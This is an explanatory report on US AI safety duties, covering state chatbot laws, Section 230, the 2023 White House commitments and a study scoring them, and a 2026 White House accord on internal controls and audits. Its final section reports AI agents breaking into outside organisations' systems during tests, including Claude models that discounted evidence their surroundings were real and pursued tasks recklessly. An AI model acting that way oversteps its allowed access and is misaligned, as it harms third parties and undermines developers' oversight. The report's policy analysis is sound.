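# Safety duties for AI platforms in US technology policy

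## What a safety duty is and who can owe one

A safety duty is a requirement that a company prevent, limit or report harm connected with what it makes or runs. Since 2023, governments in the United States have tried to place such duties on the companies behind AI platforms, meaning AI models, chatbots and the services people and businesses use to access them. The White House has collected promises from companies, and states have passed statutes that require published safety plans or particular product features. Members of Congress have proposed a general duty of care and government power over releases. Families have also gone to court. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for a federal law specifically requiring chatbot companies to test their products for harm to children, points out in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that none exists.

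Statements about safety sound similar, but six questions help to tell them apart: who owes the duty, to whom, against which harm, by what standard, who checks, and what follows a breach. A safety principle states an aim and attaches no consequence to failure. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required. An enforceable obligation allows a named party to seek a penalty, an order or damages if it is breached.

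California's SB 243 illustrates these questions. The law covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human-like relationship. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), gives the company that offers the chatbot a duty to protect users from content about suicide and self-harm. The company must keep a protocol for preventing such content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 it must also report its yearly number of referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The office collects and posts the figures, but checking is weak because the law gives it no power to inspect or fine anyone.

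### Safe for whom, and from what

SB 243 protects users from the product, but other laws protect people who may never have used it. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images, including "digital forgeries" made with AI, that are published without the consent of the person they show, and the duty is owed to that person.

Safety can also refer to large-scale harm from the most capable models. California's SB 53, which the archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime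 without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Because these meanings differ, the same product can be safe under one law and unsafe under another. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm is far below SB 53's threshold. A companion app with excellent crisis referrals could still run on a model that would help a stranger build a weapon.

### Developer, operator, host

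The company that trains a model is its developer. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

An operator offers an AI product to users, whether or not it trained the underlying model. California's SB 243 covers any company that makes a companion chatbot available in the state. In *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reminds its clients that this includes companies deploying a chatbot that someone else built. Such a company may have to renegotiate its contract with the supplier to get the records it needs for the law's yearly report.

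A host carries what other people post. The Take It Down Act's removal duty applies mainly to services that primarily provide a forum for users' content.

Meta is all three. It trains models, offers a chatbot that runs on them, and owns Facebook and Instagram. If a user gets such a company's chatbot to produce a fake nude picture of a colleague and then posts it on the company's social network, the company has trained the model, run the chatbot and hosted the post. The removal duty applies to the company because it hosted the post.

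### Section 230 and other people's words

Hosts also have a protection that authors lack. It goes back to two 1990s lawsuits over defamation on early online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe*, as the free-speech group FIRE recounts, a federal court compared CompuServe to a newsstand or a library and held that it was not liable for a forum whose contents it did not review. A New York court later reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy used screening software and "Board Leaders" to remove messages that broke its guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, the court treated that editorial control as a reason to call Prodigy the publisher of a user's alleged libel.

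This gave other services a perverse incentive not to moderate. A company that never looked at its forums was fairly safe from liability, but Arnold & Porter's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2022) explains that moderating them made a company legally responsible for everything on the site, including posts it had never moderated.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects that history. Under Section 230, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. A separate clause protects good-faith decisions to take down objectionable material. The law's stated purposes include removing disincentives to develop and use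 blocking and filtering tools.

The protection therefore depends on who made the content. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A service can itself meet that definition, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) notes that cases frequently depend on whether it does. The protection also has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. A forum is protected when it carries a stranger's libel but not when its own staff wrote the libel. Congress was thinking about message boards in 1996, and whether a chatbot's answer is more like the stranger's post or the staff's is a question for the courts hearing lawsuits over chatbot harm.

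### Rules and standards

The Take It Down Act imposes both a rule and a standard on platforms. The rule requires a platform to remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, so anyone who knows when the request arrived and when the image was removed can tell whether the platform complied. The standard requires the platform to make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies, which means somebody has to decide afterwards which efforts were reasonable.

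*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two mainly by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterward. Rules usually cost more to write but less to interpret and apply. The expense of writing a rule is worthwhile when the same situation recurs thousands of times, as takedown requests do.

Rules offer more certainty than standards but tend to cover fewer cases. SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A teenager who spends two hours and fifty minutes in a worsening conversation never sees that reminder. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), an analysis of how to regulate the most capable AI systems, also warns that rules can lead to box-ticking and to companies gaming the wording,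 and cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. (The paper calls standards "principles", a term this report uses differently.) A standard can cover cases nobody foresaw, and lawmakers can write one before they know what precautions are adequate. But standards give companies less certainty, make compliance harder for regulators to verify, and usually cost more to enforce.

Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that when a rule goes unenforced, it is fairly clear to companies that the state lacks the capacity to act, so they can break the rule to some extent with impunity. That capacity is harder to judge when a standard goes unenforced, and some companies may comply out of uncertainty. This gives an agency with few AI specialists a reason to prefer a vague standard, but only while companies remain unsure whether the agency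 can enforce it.

Rules can also be ambiguous. SB 243 sets an exact three-hour interval, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may struggle to tell which chatbots the law covers, since that can depend on whether repeated conversations count as "sustained".

### The duty of care

The most familiar standard in American law is the duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It comes from tort law, the body of law about compensation for wrongful injury, which state judges developed largely case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), to win a negligence suit, an injured person must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff an injury the law recognizes. Product liability,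 a related branch of tort law, generally depends on whether the product was defective, and the plaintiff need not show carelessness.

AI companies already owe this general duty. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, and that negligent developers of frontier models may have to pay for physical harm or property damage.

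Campaigners want Congress to write the duty down because courts provide remedies only after harm has occurred, as Nonnecke (2026) argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*. Nonnecke works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, but the point about timing is sound. The general duty is also narrower for emotional harm, and courts have been reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to go further in compensating such injuries when a model causes them by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. A statute could be drafted to cover these injuries and to let a regulator sue before anyone is hurt. The hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable, which is the main issue in the dispute over the Kids Online Safety Act.

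### Who makes duties and who enforces them

Congress can impose a duty nationwide. It can also preempt, or displace, state law, and a preemption clause may eliminate all state tort claims on a subject or preserve some. Presidents act faster through executive orders, which direct federal agencies, but a successor can revoke them. President Trump issued an order in May 2020 on how social media platforms moderate posts, and President Biden revoked it less than a year later.

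Federal agencies enforce the duties Congress assigns to them. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, enforces the Take It Down Act's removal duty. The Act treats a platform's failure to comply as a violation of a rule against unfair or deceptive practices.

State legislatures have been busier. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, bring cases on the public's behalf. Some statutes, such as SB 243, add a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for an official. The Take It Down Act instead leaves enforcement of its removal provisions to the FTC. Courts decide what all these laws mean, and they also make much of tort law.

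### One sentence, six ways

A company might print the sentence "We keep our chatbot safe for teenagers" on its website. Below are six versions of that sentence, the first two worded as the company might write them and the other four as a lawmaker might.

| Form | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|
| Safety principle | "We believe teenagers deserve a safe chatbot." |
| Voluntary commitment | "From March 1 our chatbot will refer every teenager who mentions suicide to a crisis line." |
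| Disclosure duty | "The company shall publish its protocol for teenagers in crisis and shall not misstate it." |
| Design requirement | "The chatbot shall display a crisis line's number whenever a teenage user mentions suicide." |
| Duty of care | "The company shall take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to teenagers who use the chatbot." |
| Condition of release | "The company shall not offer the chatbot to teenagers until an outside tester confirms that it refers users in crisis to help." |

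Now suppose that a 15-year-old tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and it carries on chatting without mentioning help.

The company may sincerely believe the principle, but it gives parents and regulators nothing they can check. Anyone can see whether the company keeps the commitment, but no law required it, so breaking it carries no penalty of its own, and the company can quietly drop it next year. The FTC might still treat the promise as a deceptive claim about the product.

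Under the disclosure duty, a regulator could act against a company that published a protocol it did not really have, but not against one that truthfully published a weak protocol. SB 53 narrows that gap for the largest frontier developers by requiring them to comply with the safety framework they publish. The parent gets a document that is useful mostly as evidence in some other claim.

Under the design requirement, a family can prove a breach with the transcript alone. If the statute copied SB 243's remedies, a family that could show injury from the violation could seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of its actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But a chatbot that displayed the number and then coached the same teenager through a crash diet would still meet the requirement.

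The duty of care covers the diet as well. The parent would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable steps and that this failure caused an injury, which is slow and expensive. The company could win even if the child was harmed, because the duty only requires it to take reasonable steps. A regulator could sue only if a statute gave it that power.

A condition of release takes effect earliest. If the company launched without the tester's confirmation, a regulator with power to enforce the condition could halt the service before any teenager used it. If the tester had wrongly confirmed the chatbot, the regulator could withdraw permission where the statute allowed it, while the parent would probably have to rely on the duty of care. SB 243 contains a mild version of this condition. An operator must keep its chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator maintains the crisis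 protocol, but nobody has to approve the protocol first.

The example is close to a real case. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a law combining a duty of care with mandatory risk assessments would likely have led OpenAI to catch the problem before launch. That may be right, but mostly because of the assessments. Under a duty of care alone, the more likely sequence is a launch, an injury and then a lawsuit.

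## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

In October 2022, before the White House had any promises from companies on AI safety, its Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The first of its five principles begins: "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." The office wanted testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, and independent evaluation with results made public "whenever possible". It also wanted the outcomes of this work to include "the possibility of not deploying the system".

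As a law, this would have come close to a condition of release. But it names no developer, operator or agency to carry it out, and its sentences are almost all about "systems" and "you". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* also says that the Blueprint is "non-binding", is not US government policy, and gives nobody a right to enforce in court. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), officials expected enforcement to come sector by sector, with the health department looking at AI in health care and the housing department at algorithmic discrimination in housing prices.

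The Blueprint's examples were mostly hiring algorithms, credit decisions and patient care. ChatGPT came out the month after the Blueprint, and the White House turned to the companies building models like it.

### Eight promises

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21 those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

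The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. In the introduction, the White House wrote that companies "have a duty" to make sure a product is safe before they release it. But it also called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's permission.

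| Heading | Operative words | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" | Only what the company publishes about its tests |
| Safety | "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" | Whether the company joined a forum, but not what it shared there |
| Security | "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights | Very little, since companies keep most security arrangements secret |
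| Security | "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | Whether the company offers outsiders a reward for finding flaws |
| Trust | "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated audio and images | Whether the company's output carries a mark that a tool can detect |
| Trust | "Publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses | Whether a report exists and what it covers, but not what it omits |
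| Trust | "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" | Published research, but not what priority it had |
| Trust | "help address society's greatest challenges" | Announced projects, with no measure of how much is enough |

Several of these promises are so vague that they are almost impossible to break. For example, a company could meet the promise to invest in cybersecurity by hiring one more security engineer. The seventh commitment also includes "protecting children", without specifying from what. The promises about watermarks, public reports and rewards for finding flaws are firmer, because each requires something that the public can look for.

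Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released, so on the day of the announcement the promises about particular models covered no product then available. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, called this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The fact sheet suggested a broader scope, saying that the companies had committed to test "their AI systems before their release" without mentioning a threshold.

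The companies set no end date either. They "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The White House appointed nobody to check on them in the meantime and attached no penalty to failure. (Whether a company that breaks such a promise has unlawfully deceived its customers is a separate question for the Federal Trade Commission.)

### A reporting duty for large training runs

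Three months later, on October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to give the government some information that the public could not see. He based this reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense.

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are roughly general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious risk to national security. Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, they had to report the results of any tests they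 had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication, and the use of tools to influence real or virtual events. This list closely follows the one in the companies' first commitment.

The duty applied at first to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations.

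Unlike the July promises, section 4.2 was enforceable, but it only required companies to report. Under section 4.2, a company could send alarming test results to the Commerce Department and still release the model without telling the public about them.

The department then tried to make this reporting a regular requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a proposed rule in September 2024, after a pilot survey earlier that year. Companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter, according to the summary in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

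The revocation immediately halted the requirement to share safety test results, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. Trump had called it overly burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive. The Blueprint is probably no longer in effect either, since The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* described documents of its kind as "likely no longer operative".

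In June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, though the new order aims to expand voluntary oversight without formal licensing. The Record reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, endorsed the new provisions but criticized the administration for revoking an earlier order that did some of the same things.

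### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework is less prominent than the July commitments but has lasted better. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, publishes the framework as voluntary guidance on how organizations can identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) points out that the framework came out six months before the commitments. The companies named it as an example of the shared standards they would develop and adopt.

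Lawmakers can make guidance like this binding by referring to it in legislation. Biden's order told the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, after which officials were to take steps toward making those guidelines mandatory. That plan ended when the order was revoked, but state legislators have used the same method. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, and Texas's 2025 AI law both cite the framework by name.

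### Scoring sixteen companies

Nobody in government was tracking the July commitments. The most thorough check was *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by December 31, 2024.

Because the commitments were loosely worded, the researchers first turned 30 phrases from the eight commitments into yes-or-no questions. For example, a company earned the point for limiting access to model weights only if it described restrictions on the weights themselves. A general policy on access to code or data did not count. Two of the researchers scored every company on every question, making 480 judgments each, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the initial disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments, which suggests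 that companies would also have had trouble knowing whether they were complying.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues doubt that signing earlier explains the gap. They hypothesize that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies were doing anyway. The study has no measurements from before July 2023 to test this.

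Companies did worst on the promise to secure model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each, and only Anthropic disclosed a program for detecting insider threats. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. They differ because the scoring tables give Palantir full marks by default, since to the researchers' knowledge it does not develop frontier models, while the abstract counts it among the zeros. The lower figure better reflects what companies had shown.

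Default points also inflate the best result, an average of 92.2% for watermarking and related methods of tracing content. Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. That accounts for four of Anthropic's 24 points. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged a respectable 83.9%.

Companies also scored poorly on other promises that should have been easy to document. They averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, but all 16 earned the one for reporting what their models can do, which companies would want to advertise anyway.

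### Disclosure is not conduct

All these scores measure what companies published about themselves. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, and gave no credit for work a company had not described publicly. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Adobe missed the same point for much the same reason.

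Only the sixth commitment was to publish reports on models, although the first also involved disclosing red-teaming procedures. The researchers accept that a company may have kept other promises in private, and that it may have good reason not to discuss security, since a full account of how it guards its model weights would help a thief. Still, each security point went to at least one company that develops models, so some disclosure was possible.

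A score of zero therefore means different things for different promises. On securing model weights, a company that scored zero may have had protections but kept them private. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so a zero there is much stronger evidence that the company had no suitable program.

The scoring could also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also scored each company's flagship model, although the July text covered only models beyond the frontier of the time. The scores are therefore only moderate evidence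 that a company kept its commitments and weak evidence that it broke them.

### What promises can do

The first argument for voluntary commitments is speed. The White House announced promises from seven companies less than three months after meeting with four chief executives. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding requirements take time to pass, and that in the meantime the commitments offered "some measure of accountability" and a possible framework for later government action.

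The commitments also suited the state of knowledge at the time. The White House conceded in the text that testing models for safety was "an open area of scientific inquiry". A legislature writing a rule that summer would have had to specify tests that nobody had yet worked out. Companies could agree to develop methods before anyone knew which would work, and they made some progress on marking AI-generated content. Six of the eight signatories with audio or image models sit on the steering committee of the coalition that sets an industry standard for labeling where content came from.

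Executive Order 14110 is the best evidence that promises can prepare the way for law. In July, companies voluntarily committed to red-teaming for biological and cyber risks and to protecting model weights. The order, signed in October, made reporting on these practices mandatory. Supporters made a similar point to Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, saying that commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action.

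However, a company can stop keeping a voluntary promise whenever it likes. It can also decide for itself what the promise meant, so it need not announce that it has stopped. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected that claim because sharing had to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce said it had encouraged outsiders to find flaws, but did not say that its reward program covered its AI systems. The only consequence for either company was a lost point in an academic study. The Brennan Center also had to rely on companies' own reports when it reviewed a different pledge, the AI Elections Accord.

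The clearest case of something being dropped at will, however, involves the government. In January 2025, Trump ended the mandatory reporting duty, which the government could have enforced, with a signature. Only a statute would have been hard to remove. The companies' voluntary commitments were never undone, as Wang and colleagues observe, but there was nobody to enforce them.

To fix some of the weaknesses, Wang and colleagues recommend promises that define success, fit each company's role, and come with a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing. The White House had already matched promises to companies' roles in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks because they run different platforms. Anthropic published a page matching each of its commitments to what it had done. But when a company writes its own progress report,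 the public still has to trust the company, a problem the White House's 2026 accord tries to address with outside audits.

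## The 2026 White House accord on internal controls and outside audits

On June 2, 2026, before the Trump administration turned to outside auditors, the president signed an executive order that gives federal officials up to 30 days to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models ahead of their public release. According to Fortune (2026), that was less time than some in the industry had expected. The order also has the government work with "trusted partners", who get early access to the models, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

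Developers choose whether to take part. On May 21, Trump declined to sign an earlier version and canceled an Oval Office event with technology executives. Fortune reported that he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. The order he later signed gives the government a month with each model that a developer volunteers. Section 4.2 of Biden's order, by contrast, made reporting compulsory but gave officials no time with a model before its release.

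Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers test for or what happens if they find a model alarming.

### The summer's break-ins

Over the summer, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, entered other organizations' systems. Much of the trouble came from several companies' models during tests, so a review just before release would have done little to prevent it.

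In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Duball credits this incident with starting the latest push for safety measures (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The break-in also led to a class action against OpenAI.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9, not counting a separate case that UK government testers reported. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, explains that the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned, meaning that it departed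 from what the developer wanted, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

Anthropic had made an engineering mistake, and a model had ignored the signs of it. An inspector would have had to examine both the test setup and the model to find both problems.

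OpenAI may have had a third problem. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 29 New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper had seen company emails. According to Duball's summary, executives had called for faster testing of models, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that is right, people inside the company had noticed the danger but could not get anyone to act on it.

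### One page, four layers

The Times published its report on the day that Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which were in the first group to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord.

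"Super Intelligence" in the accord's name refers to AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order of the same day that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The one-page document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and deals with companies that train and deploy frontier models.

The accord begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out four layers of "controls and audits", most of which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes word for word.

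The first layer is "robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. The signatories gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to watch for. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That clause is plainly a response to the summer's incidents. It isn't limited to training and deployment, so it also covers tests, which the promise to monitor might not because a test is arguably neither.

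The examples all concern large-scale or security harms. The list is open-ended, but a company could do everything on it without examining how its chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager.

For the second layer, each company is to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work as intended and that any problems are fixed. The value of this layer depends almost entirely on how much power the team has. At OpenAI, warnings reportedly went unheeded, and a team that could only send more warnings would not have helped. The signatories did not specify whether the team can halt a training run or a release, what budget it gets, or whether executives can overrule it.

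The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor typically checks whether an organization follows its procedures, while an evaluator typically tests the model itself. The accord accepts either one for the same task, assessing whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

That phrase sets a low bar, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a filter to stop only the crudest requests for help with a chemical weapon. If the filter stops those and lets subtler ones through, it is operating as intended, and an auditor could truthfully report this without making the public any safer.

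Finally, each company is to designate an independent committee of its board. The committee receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the auditors and evaluators, and it ensures that problems get fixed. This allows a worried employee's findings to reach the board without going through the chief executive. How well this works depends on the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of the board, so the committee's members would sit on a board led by the executive whose work they are meant to oversee.

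The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, already divides responsibility for managing large-scale risks in a similar way. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, lists four kinds of responsibility: risk ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. These correspond roughly, in order, to the accord's four layers. A company that follows the code must also describe in its safety framework who holds each responsibility, and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. DG CNECT notes that the code's measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. The accord adopts the code's structure but not its provisions on resources.

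### "Should", "committed" and "may"

The signatories said companies "should implement" the four layers, though news reports of the accord used words like "mandates" and "must". In a statute, "should" usually signals advice, and lawyers would hesitate to call it a duty.

The last sentence is firmer. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories as writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. This public promise, made by people who can speak for their companies, makes the accord a voluntary commitment and not merely a safety principle. A regulator would quote it if a company advertised its audits and never had any.

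The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This was weaker than the 2023 text, which referred to future "binding obligations", even though models had become far more capable in the intervening three years and the new accord followed a summer of break-ins.

Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball, and on the day of the signing, opponents in Congress blocked a bill on the most advanced models. Basu reports that Trump did ask Congress for one law that day, to adopt the term "Super Intelligence".

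The signatories set no penalty for failure and gave no agency the job of enforcing the accord. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) warns business buyers of AI products that the accord also names no auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When asked about misuse, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as able to deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act when a company breaks a promise to its customers.

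The companies also did not promise to publish the auditors' findings, which go to the board committee. The stated purpose of the four layers is to give the companies, customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but the public would have to base that confidence on reports it cannot read. The accord is weaker on this point than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports on what models could do.

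Securities law requires companies to tell prospective shareholders about serious risks, but the accord gives no similar right to people who might be harmed. In the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, which Basu describes in the same article, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### An overseer and some dates

Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By October 4 he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026), published by the conservative outlet RedState, describes its purpose as leading American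 AI efforts. If this is the committee he suggested, the same body has to promote the industry and police it, and those jobs will sometimes conflict.

The accord contained no deadlines. On December 3, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Reuters reported these dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and listed SpaceX among the companies in place of xAI.

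The deadlines make the accord easier to check. On January 1, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one will clearly have missed a deadline it agreed to. Most of the promises companies made in 2023 had no deadlines, so companies could put them off indefinitely.

But the deadlines are in an odd order, because companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, an auditor can measure a company's controls only against the company's own intentions. The standards issued in January may also require different expertise or deeper access than a contract signed in December provides.

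Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices. They know the systems best, and an outsider writing the standards alone could easily specify useless tests. But the companies would also be setting the standards for their own audits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the six companies had already given outsiders internal access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

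OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

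Both arrangements go further than the accord, which does not provide for any publication. They also suit the summer's problem, since an outsider who tests only the finished product would never see an agent break out of an internal test. Someone with an employee's access might see the test being set up, read the logs afterwards and hear from worried staff.

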